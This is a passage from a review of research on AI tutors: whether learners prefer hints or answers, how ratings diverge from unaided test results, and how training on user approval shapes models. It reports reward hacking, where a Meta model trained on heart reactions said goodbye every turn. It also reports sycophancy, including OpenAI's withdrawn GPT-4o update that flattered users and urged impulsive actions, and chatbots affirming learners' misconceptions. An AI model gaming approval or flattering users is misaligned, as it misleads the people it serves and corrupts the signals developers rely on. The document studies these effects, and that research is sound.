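Quiz scores also varied with how participants used the assistant, as in the fractions experiment. Those who let it write or repair their code without asking for explanations averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on how they worked. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each average covers only two to seven people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results are only suggestive.

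Both groups in the experiment reported high enjoyment, but their answers differed when the researchers asked how much they had learned. An employer that asked its programmers only whether they had enjoyed the training would have missed that difference.

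## Do learners prefer AI tutors that give answers?

Learners' preferences have differed between studies. Business students at Northwestern University preferred a tutor that held back answers over ordinary ChatGPT. Robotics students in Switzerland preferred a tutor that answered well-worded requests over one that replied with questions. More university instructors preferred a chatbot that gave them long lists of suggestions than preferred one that asked them to reflect. In the Turkish trial, the guided tutor had the higher estimate on every survey question.

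To find out whether such preferences harm learning, researchers need learners' ratings of both tutors and an unaided test afterwards. Few studies have the ratings and the test, and fewer still include a chatbot that gives answers freely.

### A homework tutor that students liked better than ChatGPT

Robert Bray and Sébastien Martin of Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management built a tutor for one of Bray's data-analytics courses. According to Kellogg Insight's *Say Hello to Your New AI Study Buddy* (2026), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o instructions for each homework assignment, telling it to offer small hints and not to "blurt out the answer." The course had 19 quizzes, each with optional preparatory homework. Before each quiz, Bray randomly assigned half the students to do the homework with the tutor and the other half with standard ChatGPT.

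The comparison covered 17,946 homework questions. With the tutor, 47% of students reported a "very positive experience", compared with 26% for ChatGPT. The gap was smaller for usefulness, with 40% calling the tutor "very helpful" and 30% saying the same of ChatGPT. Students' preference for the tutor grew as the assignments became more complex. They spent about as long on the homework with the tutor's hints as with ChatGPT, and attempted about as many questions.

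Average quiz scores were about the same after either kind of homework. But the quizzes tested whether students could analyse data with code while using ChatGPT, which could have made up for anything they had failed to learn from their homework. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these students preferred hints but weak evidence about what they learned from them. Bray also taught the course, and students who knew he had built the tutor may have rated it generously.

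Guided tutors do not always lead to higher scores than unrestricted chatbots on tests taken without AI. In an experiment that Contractor and Reyes review, students practised and then took a 15-question exam without AI. Students given guided access to AI during practice scored 0.12 SD below the control group, and those given unrestricted access scored 0.04 SD above it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The students with AI had attempted fewer practice questions than the control group.

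In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Google reported a milder preference for a tutor designed to teach. Learners spent 45 minutes with either Gemini 1.0, a general-purpose model, or LearnLM-Tutor, a version of it adapted for teaching, and then answered seven questions about the tutor. They rated LearnLM-Tutor higher on most questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for their confidence that they could later apply on their own what they had learned, which is a form of perceived learning.

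### Twice the time and less frustration

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested whether a guided tutor annoys people who are struggling. Its participants were 400 American adults who could not yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation. One practice problem described a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needed none, so the answer was 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

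Participants tried three such problems. After each attempt, a quarter saw only the correct equation, a quarter also read a ready-made explanation, and a quarter read that explanation plus a few sentences a language model wrote about their mistake. The last quarter chatted with a Socratic tutor, which broke the problem into smaller questions and gave the equation only if the participant had not found it after six of the tutor's replies. Everyone then rated the session and took a five-question test without help.

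Before collecting data, Asher and colleagues predicted that the Socratic tutor, which withheld the answer, would teach no more than written explanations and would feel more effortful and emotionally draining. The results contradicted both predictions. On three test questions that were harder versions of the practice problems, students in the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than those in the groups that read explanations. They also rated the feedback as more effective (by 0.34 SD), thought it had prepared them better for the test (0.52 SD), and found the session more interesting (0.38 SD) and less frustrating (0.39 SD).

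The advantage in learning was narrower than the advantage in ratings. It was barely statistically significant and did not extend to the other two test questions, which went beyond what participants had practised. The Socratic group also spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 minutes for the other groups, which might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more fence problems. Still, participants did not seem to mind the time, and those who had known least at the start reported the largest drop in perceived cost.

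Participants who corrected more of their own mistakes with the tutor's help were less frustrated and more interested, and they did better on the test. The tutor led them to the right equation after 64% of their errors. More capable participants may have both corrected more errors and enjoyed the session more, so the link doesn't prove that success made the questions bearable. But it fits the earlier finding that difficulty helps people who can overcome it. Participants might have rated the tutor much lower if they had left most of its questions unanswered.

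Asher and colleagues also found a gap between ratings and learning. Participants in the three groups that received some explanation, including the Socratic group, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more effective than did those who saw only the correct equation, but they did not score reliably higher on the test. Including the Socratic group overstates the gap for written explanations. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, participants rated written explanations about a third of an SD more effective than the bare equation but scored only about 0.1 SD higher after reading them, a test difference too small for the experiment to detect.

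No group had a chatbot that would solve the problem on request. Everyone had to attempt each problem before getting help, so the experiment does not show what people would choose if they could skip the attempt. Participants also received a fixed $4, which removed the pressure of a deadline or a grade.

### A Socratic tutor that students rated lower

Students in a graduate course on mobile robotics at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, rated a Socratic tutor lower than one that gave answers. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, randomly assigned the students to one of two tutors built on GPT-5 and the course materials. The Socratic tutor responded to every request with open-ended questions. The prompt-refinement tutor answered requests that were clear and either showed the student's own thinking or asked about a concept. For any other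 request, it suggested two better versions.

The prompt-refinement tutor discouraged students from simply asking for a solution, so it was not a pure answer-giving tutor. But its requirements were easier to meet. In the last of three lab sessions, students copied 17 of its 35 suggested rewordings unchanged.

Students who used the prompt-refinement tutor rated it about 0.5 SD higher for learning than the Socratic group rated theirs, and 0.6 SD higher for help with writing useful prompts. They also rated it 0.5 SD higher for getting the task done, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

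In each session, students took a short test, programmed for 75 minutes with their tutor available, and took another test. The two groups learned about equally in the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other (confidence interval 0.14 to 1.30).

That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the Socratic group had scored about half an SD lower on the test before the session and finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. A group that scores unusually low on one test will often score higher on the next without learning more, because the low score was partly bad luck. The tests before and after the session also used partly different kinds of question. The analysis covers only the 66 students who attended the third session, so it leaves out anyone who had given up on a tutor by then. The ratings did favour the tutor that taught no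 more and possibly less, but the evidence that it taught less comes from only one of the three sessions.

Brender and colleagues think the ratings mainly reflected ease of use. The first session may also have mattered, because the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse than the other group on its programming tasks. The group later caught up, but students may still have rated the tutor lower because they had fallen behind at first.

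After the labs, students worked in teams on a three-week project and could use a version of the course chatbot without tutoring rules. Of the 29 students who used it after having the Socratic tutor, 13 mostly asked for explanations and concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the prompt-refinement tutor. Teams with more members who asked for explanations did better in an oral exam on the theory behind their project than teams with more members who mainly asked for help with errors.

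This suggests that the Socratic tutor may have encouraged better habits. It doesn't show that the tutor improved students' later independent work, because the researchers report no direct effect on exam scores. Motivated students may both ask for more explanations and do better in exams. If the tutor did encourage better habits, ratings of it would have been a poor way to detect the improvement.

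### Preferring one chatbot and crediting another

People can also prefer one chatbot while believing they learned more from another. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) asked 41 university instructors, including teaching assistants and staff, to discuss a real teaching problem for up to ten minutes with each of two chatbots, in varying order. One chatbot asked short reflective questions, writing a median of 431 words per instructor, while the other gave long lists of strategies, writing a median of 1,765. *TeachingCoach* (Molnar, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of participants, month and results, so the two papers appear to describe a single study.

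Of the 41 instructors, 21 preferred the chatbot that gave lists and 13 preferred the one that asked questions. Chen and colleagues also asked the instructors what they had learned that they would use in their next class, and how they had learned it. Based on the answers, the researchers credited the questioning chatbot in 18 cases and the list-giving chatbot in 13. These judgments matched the instructors' preferences in only 39% of cases, and about a third would have matched by chance.

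Nobody tested what the instructors had learned, so they may have been wrong about which chatbot taught them more. Still, some apparently thought that the questions had taught them more and preferred the lists anyway, which complicates the explanation that people avoid effort because they mistake it for poor learning. One said of the questioning chatbot, "I just want it to give me the solution". That preference is sensible for someone who has to teach a class tomorrow, even if being given solutions isn't the best way to become a better teacher.

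The chatbots differed in their underlying models as well as their style. The questioning one used a version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, that the researchers had trained further on invented conversations about teaching. The list-giving one used a newer OpenAI model. Instructors rated the two about equally for clarity, tone and encouraging reflection, but rated the list-giving chatbot higher for advice they could act on. That higher rating may reflect the quality of the suggestions as well as whether they came as answers or questions.

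### What makes students call feedback helpful

Students sometimes rate individual messages from a tutor rather than the tutor as a whole. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* covers an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where an AI tutor commented on a student's program whenever it failed a test, and the student could rate the comment. The dataset has 10,235 submissions from two semesters, and students rated the feedback on about 38% of them.

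The researchers used a language model to label each comment, for example by whether it identified the mistake, gave useful guidance or revealed the answer. They also used it to judge how much of the comment the student acted on in the next submission. They then estimated how each feature was related to a "helpful" rating, holding the others constant.

The odds that students rated a comment helpful were about 54% higher when they acted on every sentence of it than when they acted on none. Useful guidance raised the odds by about 42%, while clearly identifying the mistake lowered them by about 41%. Students therefore seem to have disliked being told what was wrong unless the tutor also helped them move on.

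Withholding the answer made no detectable difference to ratings. The estimate was 19% lower odds, but the data are compatible with anything from 41% lower to 13% higher. The uncertainty is large because few of the tutors' comments revealed an answer, about 6% in the first semester and fewer than 1% in the second. The second semester's tutor got higher ratings. Different students took the course each time, so the tutor may not have been the cause, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that students rate a tutor lower for withholding answers.

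Together, the features explained very little of the variation in ratings, so a comment's rating depended mostly on things the researchers had not measured. "Helpful" is also hard to interpret because the top two options on the scale were "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed", which may have led students to rate whether their program now worked. In both semesters, students who acted on a comment that revealed an answer were more likely to apply it correctly, and the researchers suspect that they were copying. A tutor that gives answers could therefore score well on this scale even if its users learned nothing. The study had no learning test to check whether this happened.

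### Learning gains that course evaluations missed

Ratings can also fail to show a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, the researchers encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools and randomly assigned them to introduce the tools at once or wait a term. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Many of the tools were coaches or tutors that asked questions, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

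The researchers measured learning with proctored exams and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes. Students scored 0.32 SD higher relative to the classes that waited for the tools, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Course evaluations did not detectably change (−0.11 SD), so a university that judged the tools by them would have seen no reason to keep the tools.

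The researchers excluded ten class-terms in which students could have used AI during the exam, although they had not planned to do so before the trial began. This was reasonable because AI help would have made the exam scores equivalent to practice scores, but it makes the exact size of the gain somewhat uncertain. The course evaluations and exam scores also come from slightly different sets of classes.

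The evaluations may have missed the gain because they asked about the course or the instructor. A student might like the new AI tutor and still give the same rating to a course with early lectures and a hard final. In a survey of the classes that had the tools, students were 16 times as likely to say the AI aids had improved their educational experience as to say they had worsened it. Only 2,019 of the 4,898 invited students replied, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, the two results show that satisfaction in the same classes can be flat or very high, depending on what students are asked to rate.

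Some students mentioned hints as a strength, and one liked that the tool "doesn't give answers to my hw questions right away". But only 2% of those who described what they valued mentioned support for critical thinking, compared with 49% who mentioned practice and exam preparation. Many students seem to have liked the tools for the practice, which is also a plausible reason for the higher exam scores.

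Engagement and learning seem to have risen together when Harvard physics students used an AI tutor. Greg Kestin, one of the researchers on the Harvard lecture experiment, and Kelly Miller designed the chatbot for a large physics course. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported preliminary findings that students might learn up to twice as much with it. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the paper on the trial by Kestin, Miller and colleagues, compared the tutor with teaching that was already more effective than a lecture.

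Engagement differs from satisfaction, though, and it can fade. The researchers had prompted the tutor to use emojis, and KQED cautioned that these might not hold students' interest for long. Kestin planned to test the tutor for a full semester. He had also tried it for homework and saw promising signs for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

### Why do the results differ?

The table sets the ratings beside the test results. It leaves out the Harvard tutor, because engagement is not a satisfaction rating.

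| Study | Comparison | Rated higher | Scored higher | Unaided test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg Insight, MBA students | Course tutor with hints or ChatGPT | Course tutor | No meaningful difference | No, students could use ChatGPT |
| Asher and colleagues, 400 adults | Socratic tutor or written explanations | Socratic tutor | Socratic tutor, on problems like those practised | Yes |
| Asher and colleagues, same adults | Written explanations or only the correct answer | Written explanations | No reliable difference | Yes |
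| Brender and colleagues, 66 robotics students | Socratic tutor or prompt-refinement tutor | Prompt-refinement tutor | Socratic tutor gained more in one of three sessions | Yes |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 7,200 students | Instructors' AI tools or a term's wait | No detectable difference | Classes with AI tools | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 41 instructors | Questioning chatbot or list-giving chatbot | List-giving chatbot | Not tested | No test |

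The studies differ in several ways at once, so any explanation of the pattern is tentative. One obvious possibility is that some tutors gave better help. Asher and colleagues gave their Socratic tutor the correct equation and an explanation of it, and Bray and Martin gave their tutor instructions for each assignment. Learners who prefer such a tutor to a general chatbot may like its accuracy or its fit with the course more than its hints. Quality is less likely to explain the robotics result, because both tutors used the same model and course materials.

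Guidance usually takes time, and learners sometimes resent that. The instructors who preferred lists often wanted quick answers, and the Northwestern tutor, which students liked, did not slow them down. But participants found the fence problems less frustrating with the Socratic tutor, even though they took nearly twice as long, and they usually reached the answer. Learners seem to mind the extra time less if they feel they are making progress, although no study here varied session length while keeping the success rate the same.

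The stakes might also affect whether learners prefer to be given answers. A person with a fixed fee and no deadline is free to explore a question, while an instructor with a class to prepare has a reason to want the solution. The evidence is weak because nobody randomly assigned the stakes. The Turkish pupils gave their guided tutor good ratings even though their practice marks counted towards their grades.

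Experience seems to shift preferences, at least among the instructors. Of those who had taught for three years or more, 75% rated the list-giving chatbot higher for practical advice, while less experienced instructors had no consistent preference. An experienced teacher can pick out the two suggestions in ten that would work in her class, but a new teacher may need questions to work out what her problem is. The fence experiment is consistent with this, since the Socratic tutor reduced the perceived cost most for people who knew least. This is encouraging because beginners are also least able to judge a finished answer.

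The result also depends on the question researchers ask. At Northwestern, the tutor's lead over ChatGPT was 21 percentage points when students described their experience and 10 points when they judged how helpful it was. Instructors gave different answers when asked which chatbot they preferred and which had taught them something. Berkeley's students rated comments on a scale that mentioned whether their code was fixed. A developer could find a question to support the claim that learners like hints or the claim that they like answers.

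## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval?

The model writes more of whatever earned approval, which may differ from what its developers wanted. When Meta trained a chatbot partly on users' heart emojis, hearts became more common, and so did replies that said goodbye for no reason. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and it suspects that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly responsible. Nobody seems to have trained a tutor on learners' ratings and then tested what its pupils could do alone. Any harm to learning is therefore an inference, and it depends on the correlation between ratings and learning, which researchers don't yet know.

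### From a choice to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes two replies to the pupil with the percentages worksheet, one with the complete solution and one with a hint, and she clicks on the one she prefers. The reward model turns many such choices into a score for each reply. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

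Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 73% of pupils choose the solution over the hint, the solution should end up about one point ahead.

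Learning can affect these scores only through the pupil's choice between the hint and the solution. She may prefer the hint because she expects to learn more from it, and if pupils' expectations are accurate, the scores will partly reflect learning. But she chooses as soon as she has read the replies, a day before her teacher sets a problem to solve without the chatbot. The developer records only her question, the two replies and her click, so if she chose the solution and fails the next day, the solution keeps its high score.

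A developer could instead collect the rating after an unaided test. Learners would then have better evidence of how much they had learned, though perhaps not enough to judge it accurately. In the Turkish trial, pupils gave their opinions straight after an exam, and those whose marks had suffered from the standard chatbot did not report doing worse.

Many approval signals are clicks on a single reply, such as a thumb or a heart, so the developer trains the reward model to predict the probability of a click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much information a rating of one reply loses compared with a choice between two. They took a public dataset of paired choices, discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as liked or disliked. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting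 which of two replies people preferred than one trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

A single rating can be hard to interpret. A pupil who clicks thumbs-up at the end of a conversation may be rewarding the last reply or an earlier one, or she may just be glad to have finished her worksheet.

### The best-rated of several replies

One simple way to train on scores is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot to write more like the highest-scoring one. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate how this could affect learning.

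Imagine all the replies that a chatbot might write to one pupil at one moment. Each would earn some approval from her and teach her something. Express both in SDs across those replies, with the average reply at zero, and let r be the correlation between them. If the relationship is a straight line, then

learning = r × approval + a part unrelated to approval

Choosing the reply with the highest approval doesn't change the average of the part of learning unrelated to approval, which is zero, so the expected learning from that reply is r times its expected approval. If approval follows a bell curve, the best-rated of two random replies is on average 0.56 SD above the mean, and the best-rated of 16 is 1.77 SD above it.

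| Replies to choose from | Change in approval | Change in learning if r = −0.3 | Change in learning if r = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 SD | −0.17 SD | +0.17 SD |
| 4 | +1.03 SD | −0.31 SD | +0.31 SD |
| 16 | +1.77 SD | −0.53 SD | +0.53 SD |

Approval rises by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who tracked only approval could not tell whether pupils were learning more or less.

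The SD of learning in this table measures how much the possible replies to one pupil differ in what they teach. It is different from the SD of exam marks used to compare teaching methods. A single reply may have little effect. If one SD is worth one mark out of 100, a fall of 0.53 SD lowers the pupil's score by about half a mark. The loss could grow if the chatbot made the same kind of choice throughout a course.

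The calculation also assumes that the developer can select replies by the pupil's actual approval, but a reward model only predicts it. If the model's scores correlate with her approval at 0.7, and its errors are unrelated to learning, the learning loss with 16 replies shrinks from 0.53 to 0.37 SD. Real training could also have larger effects than a single selection, because the developer can repeat the process, starting each time from a chatbot that already writes more popular replies. The relationship between approval and learning may also not be linear. Mild encouragement might help both, while extreme flattery might help neither.

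The important unknown is r for tutoring replies, which is how strongly approval and learning are related across the many replies that one tutor might write. The robotics students and the participants in the fence experiment disagreed about Socratic tutors, which suggests that r could be positive or negative, but comparing two whole tutors cannot show its value. The Berkeley programming course had ratings of thousands of individual comments but did not test learning.

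Researchers could estimate r by giving pupils randomly chosen replies to the same problem, asking them to rate the reply immediately, and then giving them a matching problem to solve without help. Each pupil can see a problem for the first time only once, so the researchers would have to compare each reply's average rating with its average test result. r might differ between beginners and advanced pupils, or between mathematics and essay writing.

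If approval and learning have a positive correlation of r = 0.3, choosing the most approved of 16 replies improves learning by 0.53 SD. Choosing the reply that produces the most learning would improve it by 1.77 SD, if anyone could identify that reply in advance.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, trained a language model on a real approval signal and then measured its effect on live users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was associated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people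 who like a product will probably both praise it and return to it.

They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The reward model's average score on a fixed set of questions predicted how hearts had changed across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. Then they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model by repeated best-of-4 selection. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on expert annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

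| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users, so the training clearly caused the rise in hearts. But the rise was small in absolute terms, because a 28% increase on one heart per 1,000 replies is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

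Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the lighter version and 16% for the heavier one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the scores in the table are on that scale, the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions implies that annotators would prefer the third version's reply about 44% of the time, a modest loss from the 50% that would mean a tie. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness rose together, so the loss doesn't show that users liked unhelpful replies. It came from training partly for a different goal.

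The goodbyes appeared because users often add a heart to close a friendly conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so training favoured farewells. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye every turn while the user was still typing. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through a feature correlated with approval in the training data instead of by giving better replies.

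Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many questions. A similar drop would be a serious fault in a guided tutor, which depends on the learner's next attempt. But the questions Han and colleagues counted were offers such as "How can I help you further?", and a tutor's question about the next step of a problem might earn or lose hearts.

The visible changes were mostly in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, though users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. This signal alone would be a bad guide for teaching mathematics. The experiment shows that training on approval works and has side effects, but because Meta's users were not asking to be taught, it provides little evidence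 about which side effects a tutor would have.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case involved more users but was measured less. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

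OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

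OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. Such a comparison would have shown how much of the flattery came from users' ratings, as Meta's comparison of three versions did for hearts. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

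User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update first, and their thumbs ratings, choices between replies and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and launched the update because of the users' positive response. Using more ratings to check a model trained on ratings is a weak safeguard, because a reply that pleases people for the wrong reason will pass both times. Universities face a milder version of this problem when they judge a teacher's improvement by the same course evaluations that she is trying to raise.

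OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who regrets a reply's bad advice a month later could then lower that reply's score. Long-term satisfaction might still miss a loss of skill, because a pupil who always has the chatbot available may stay satisfied without finding out what she can't do alone.

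### Do users rate flattery higher?

Several experiments suggest that users approve of sycophantic replies, up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one.

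In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, the difference on a seven-point scale was about one point for how right they felt and half a point for their willingness to make amends. Nobody could check who was at fault in those conflicts, so the evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes, where their judgement could be compared with the forum's verdict.

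Another experiment asked people to choose between chatbots, which produces data closer to what developers use for reward models. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who saw only the choices would not know why people made them.

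Too much flattery can lower users' approval. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people evaluated replies to personal and work conflicts, written at five levels from critical to extremely flattering. They rated neutral or mildly affirming replies higher in quality than critical or sycophantic ones. In most conditions, they also found the most flattering replies less warm. If this holds for other topics, training on accurate ratings would favour mild affirmation over extreme flattery.

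In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. In the "objective" condition, they instructed it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. In two others, they instructed it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and in the fourth they gave it no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended up right 82% of the time in the objective condition, 60% with no special instructions, 45% when mildly sycophantic and 9% when strongly sycophantic.

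Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They gave the objective version an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Ratings like these would lead a developer away from the most reliable version and give no reason to prefer the ordinary version to one that gave in to almost any pressure.

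Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so participants were not knowingly rewarding false answers. The instructions changed tone along with agreement, so the low ratings may have been a reaction to blunt phrasing. This matters for tutoring because a tutor has to tell pupils when they are wrong. A kinder way of correcting mistakes could keep both accuracy and approval if tone caused the low ratings, but no change of wording would fully solve the problem if pupils dislike the disagreement itself.

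In a second experiment, 198 other participants wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An automatic grader scored the emails on a scale from 0 to 5. They improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points, with no detectable difference in final quality between the versions. Participants could see the feedback while revising, so these are practice scores. Still, the more accurate version gave no visible advantage on a simple task, and users had little reason to prefer it.

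### Approval of replies that encourage dependence

Ratings from ordinary use show a related pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or down. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which someone handed a moral judgement or a personal decision to Claude. For example, a user might ask for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner and return for each next line. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

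Ratings were different when the conversation showed that harm had already happened. Thumbs-up were much less common than average when there were signs that the user had acted on a decision or judgement that was not really her own, probably because these conversations often included regret. Thumbs-up were more common than average when the user had adopted a false belief. People can only mark a reply down for harm they have noticed, and a false belief feels the same as a true one. A pupil who wrongly thinks she understands percentages is similarly unaware of her mistake.

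The comparison has limits. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues also say that losing a skill is not in itself disempowering, so a pupil who copies her homework would not necessarily count as disempowered in their data.

Their other experiment counts against a simple prediction that training on user approval will cause harm. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to tempt Claude into fostering dependence, sampled 32 replies to each, and used best-of-n selection with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing n did not clearly raise or lower the share of replies that encouraged dependence. The reward model did not reliably penalise such replies, but it rewarded them less strongly than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest.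 A developer's reward model reflects more than what users like, and those other influences can partly offset the push towards encouraging dependence.

### Novices who could not tell the difference

The study most relevant to learning concerns people with mistaken beliefs about a task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning debugged two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions. One agreed with the misconceptions and the other corrected them. When a student had no misconception, the two were meant to behave alike.

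With the correcting chatbot, students achieved about 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance. With the agreeing chatbot, they achieved about 5%, which was not reliably better than no improvement. Before and after each task, students took a quiz in which they judged statements about the task and said how confident they were. Their confidence moved towards the correct answers only after using the correcting chatbot. The number of statements they got right did not differ detectably, so the gain in knowledge was narrower than the gain in debugging, which students did with the chatbot's help.

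Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said afterwards that they had noticed no difference. This looks like an r near zero in the worked example. Training on these ratings would neither have favoured the agreeing chatbot nor removed its fault. With 24 people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for either chatbot. Developers who want a tutor to correct misconceptions would need some other signal, at least for beginners.

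### What tutors are trained on now

Developers of AI tutors rarely seem to use learners' ratings as the reward. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews the usual methods. Some developers train on dialogues written by experts or generated by a model. Some have a general language model score replies against a list of teaching criteria. Others reward a tutor when a simulated student later solves the problem. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) instead rewards a tutor when a model predicts that the student's next answer will be correct.

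An AI judge's score, even one labelled "helpfulness", measures how well a reply meets criteria that a researcher wrote, not whether users approve of it. Those criteria often favour hints over complete answers, which real learners may or may not prefer. A tutor that scores well with an AI judge could ask questions that leave a weak pupil stuck, and the annoyed pupil would then be right to rate it low, despite the judge's score.

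AI judges don't agree closely with human judges either. *ExplainRoute* (2026), which evaluated programming tutors designed not to give answers, had three teaching assistants rate 200 replies on the same five criteria that a language model judge used. The two sets of scores correlated moderately (0.57). The teaching assistants also rated a version of the tutor that lacked information about the learner's state much higher than the AI judge did, at an average of 3.92 versus 2.82. The assistants agreed only fairly well among themselves, so part of the mismatch is human inconsistency. Their scores are also a poor stand-in for learners' ratings, because they were teaching staff.

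*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests ways for a tutor to learn each student's preferred style of explanation from a series of choices between replies. The students are language models acting out short written profiles, and the only human judgements came from two of the researchers, who checked the simulated choices. The project therefore shows how a tutor could learn preferences, but not what real students prefer. The researchers warn in their ethics statement that the preferred style may not be the one that best supports learning, and they advise combining preferences with measures of learning.

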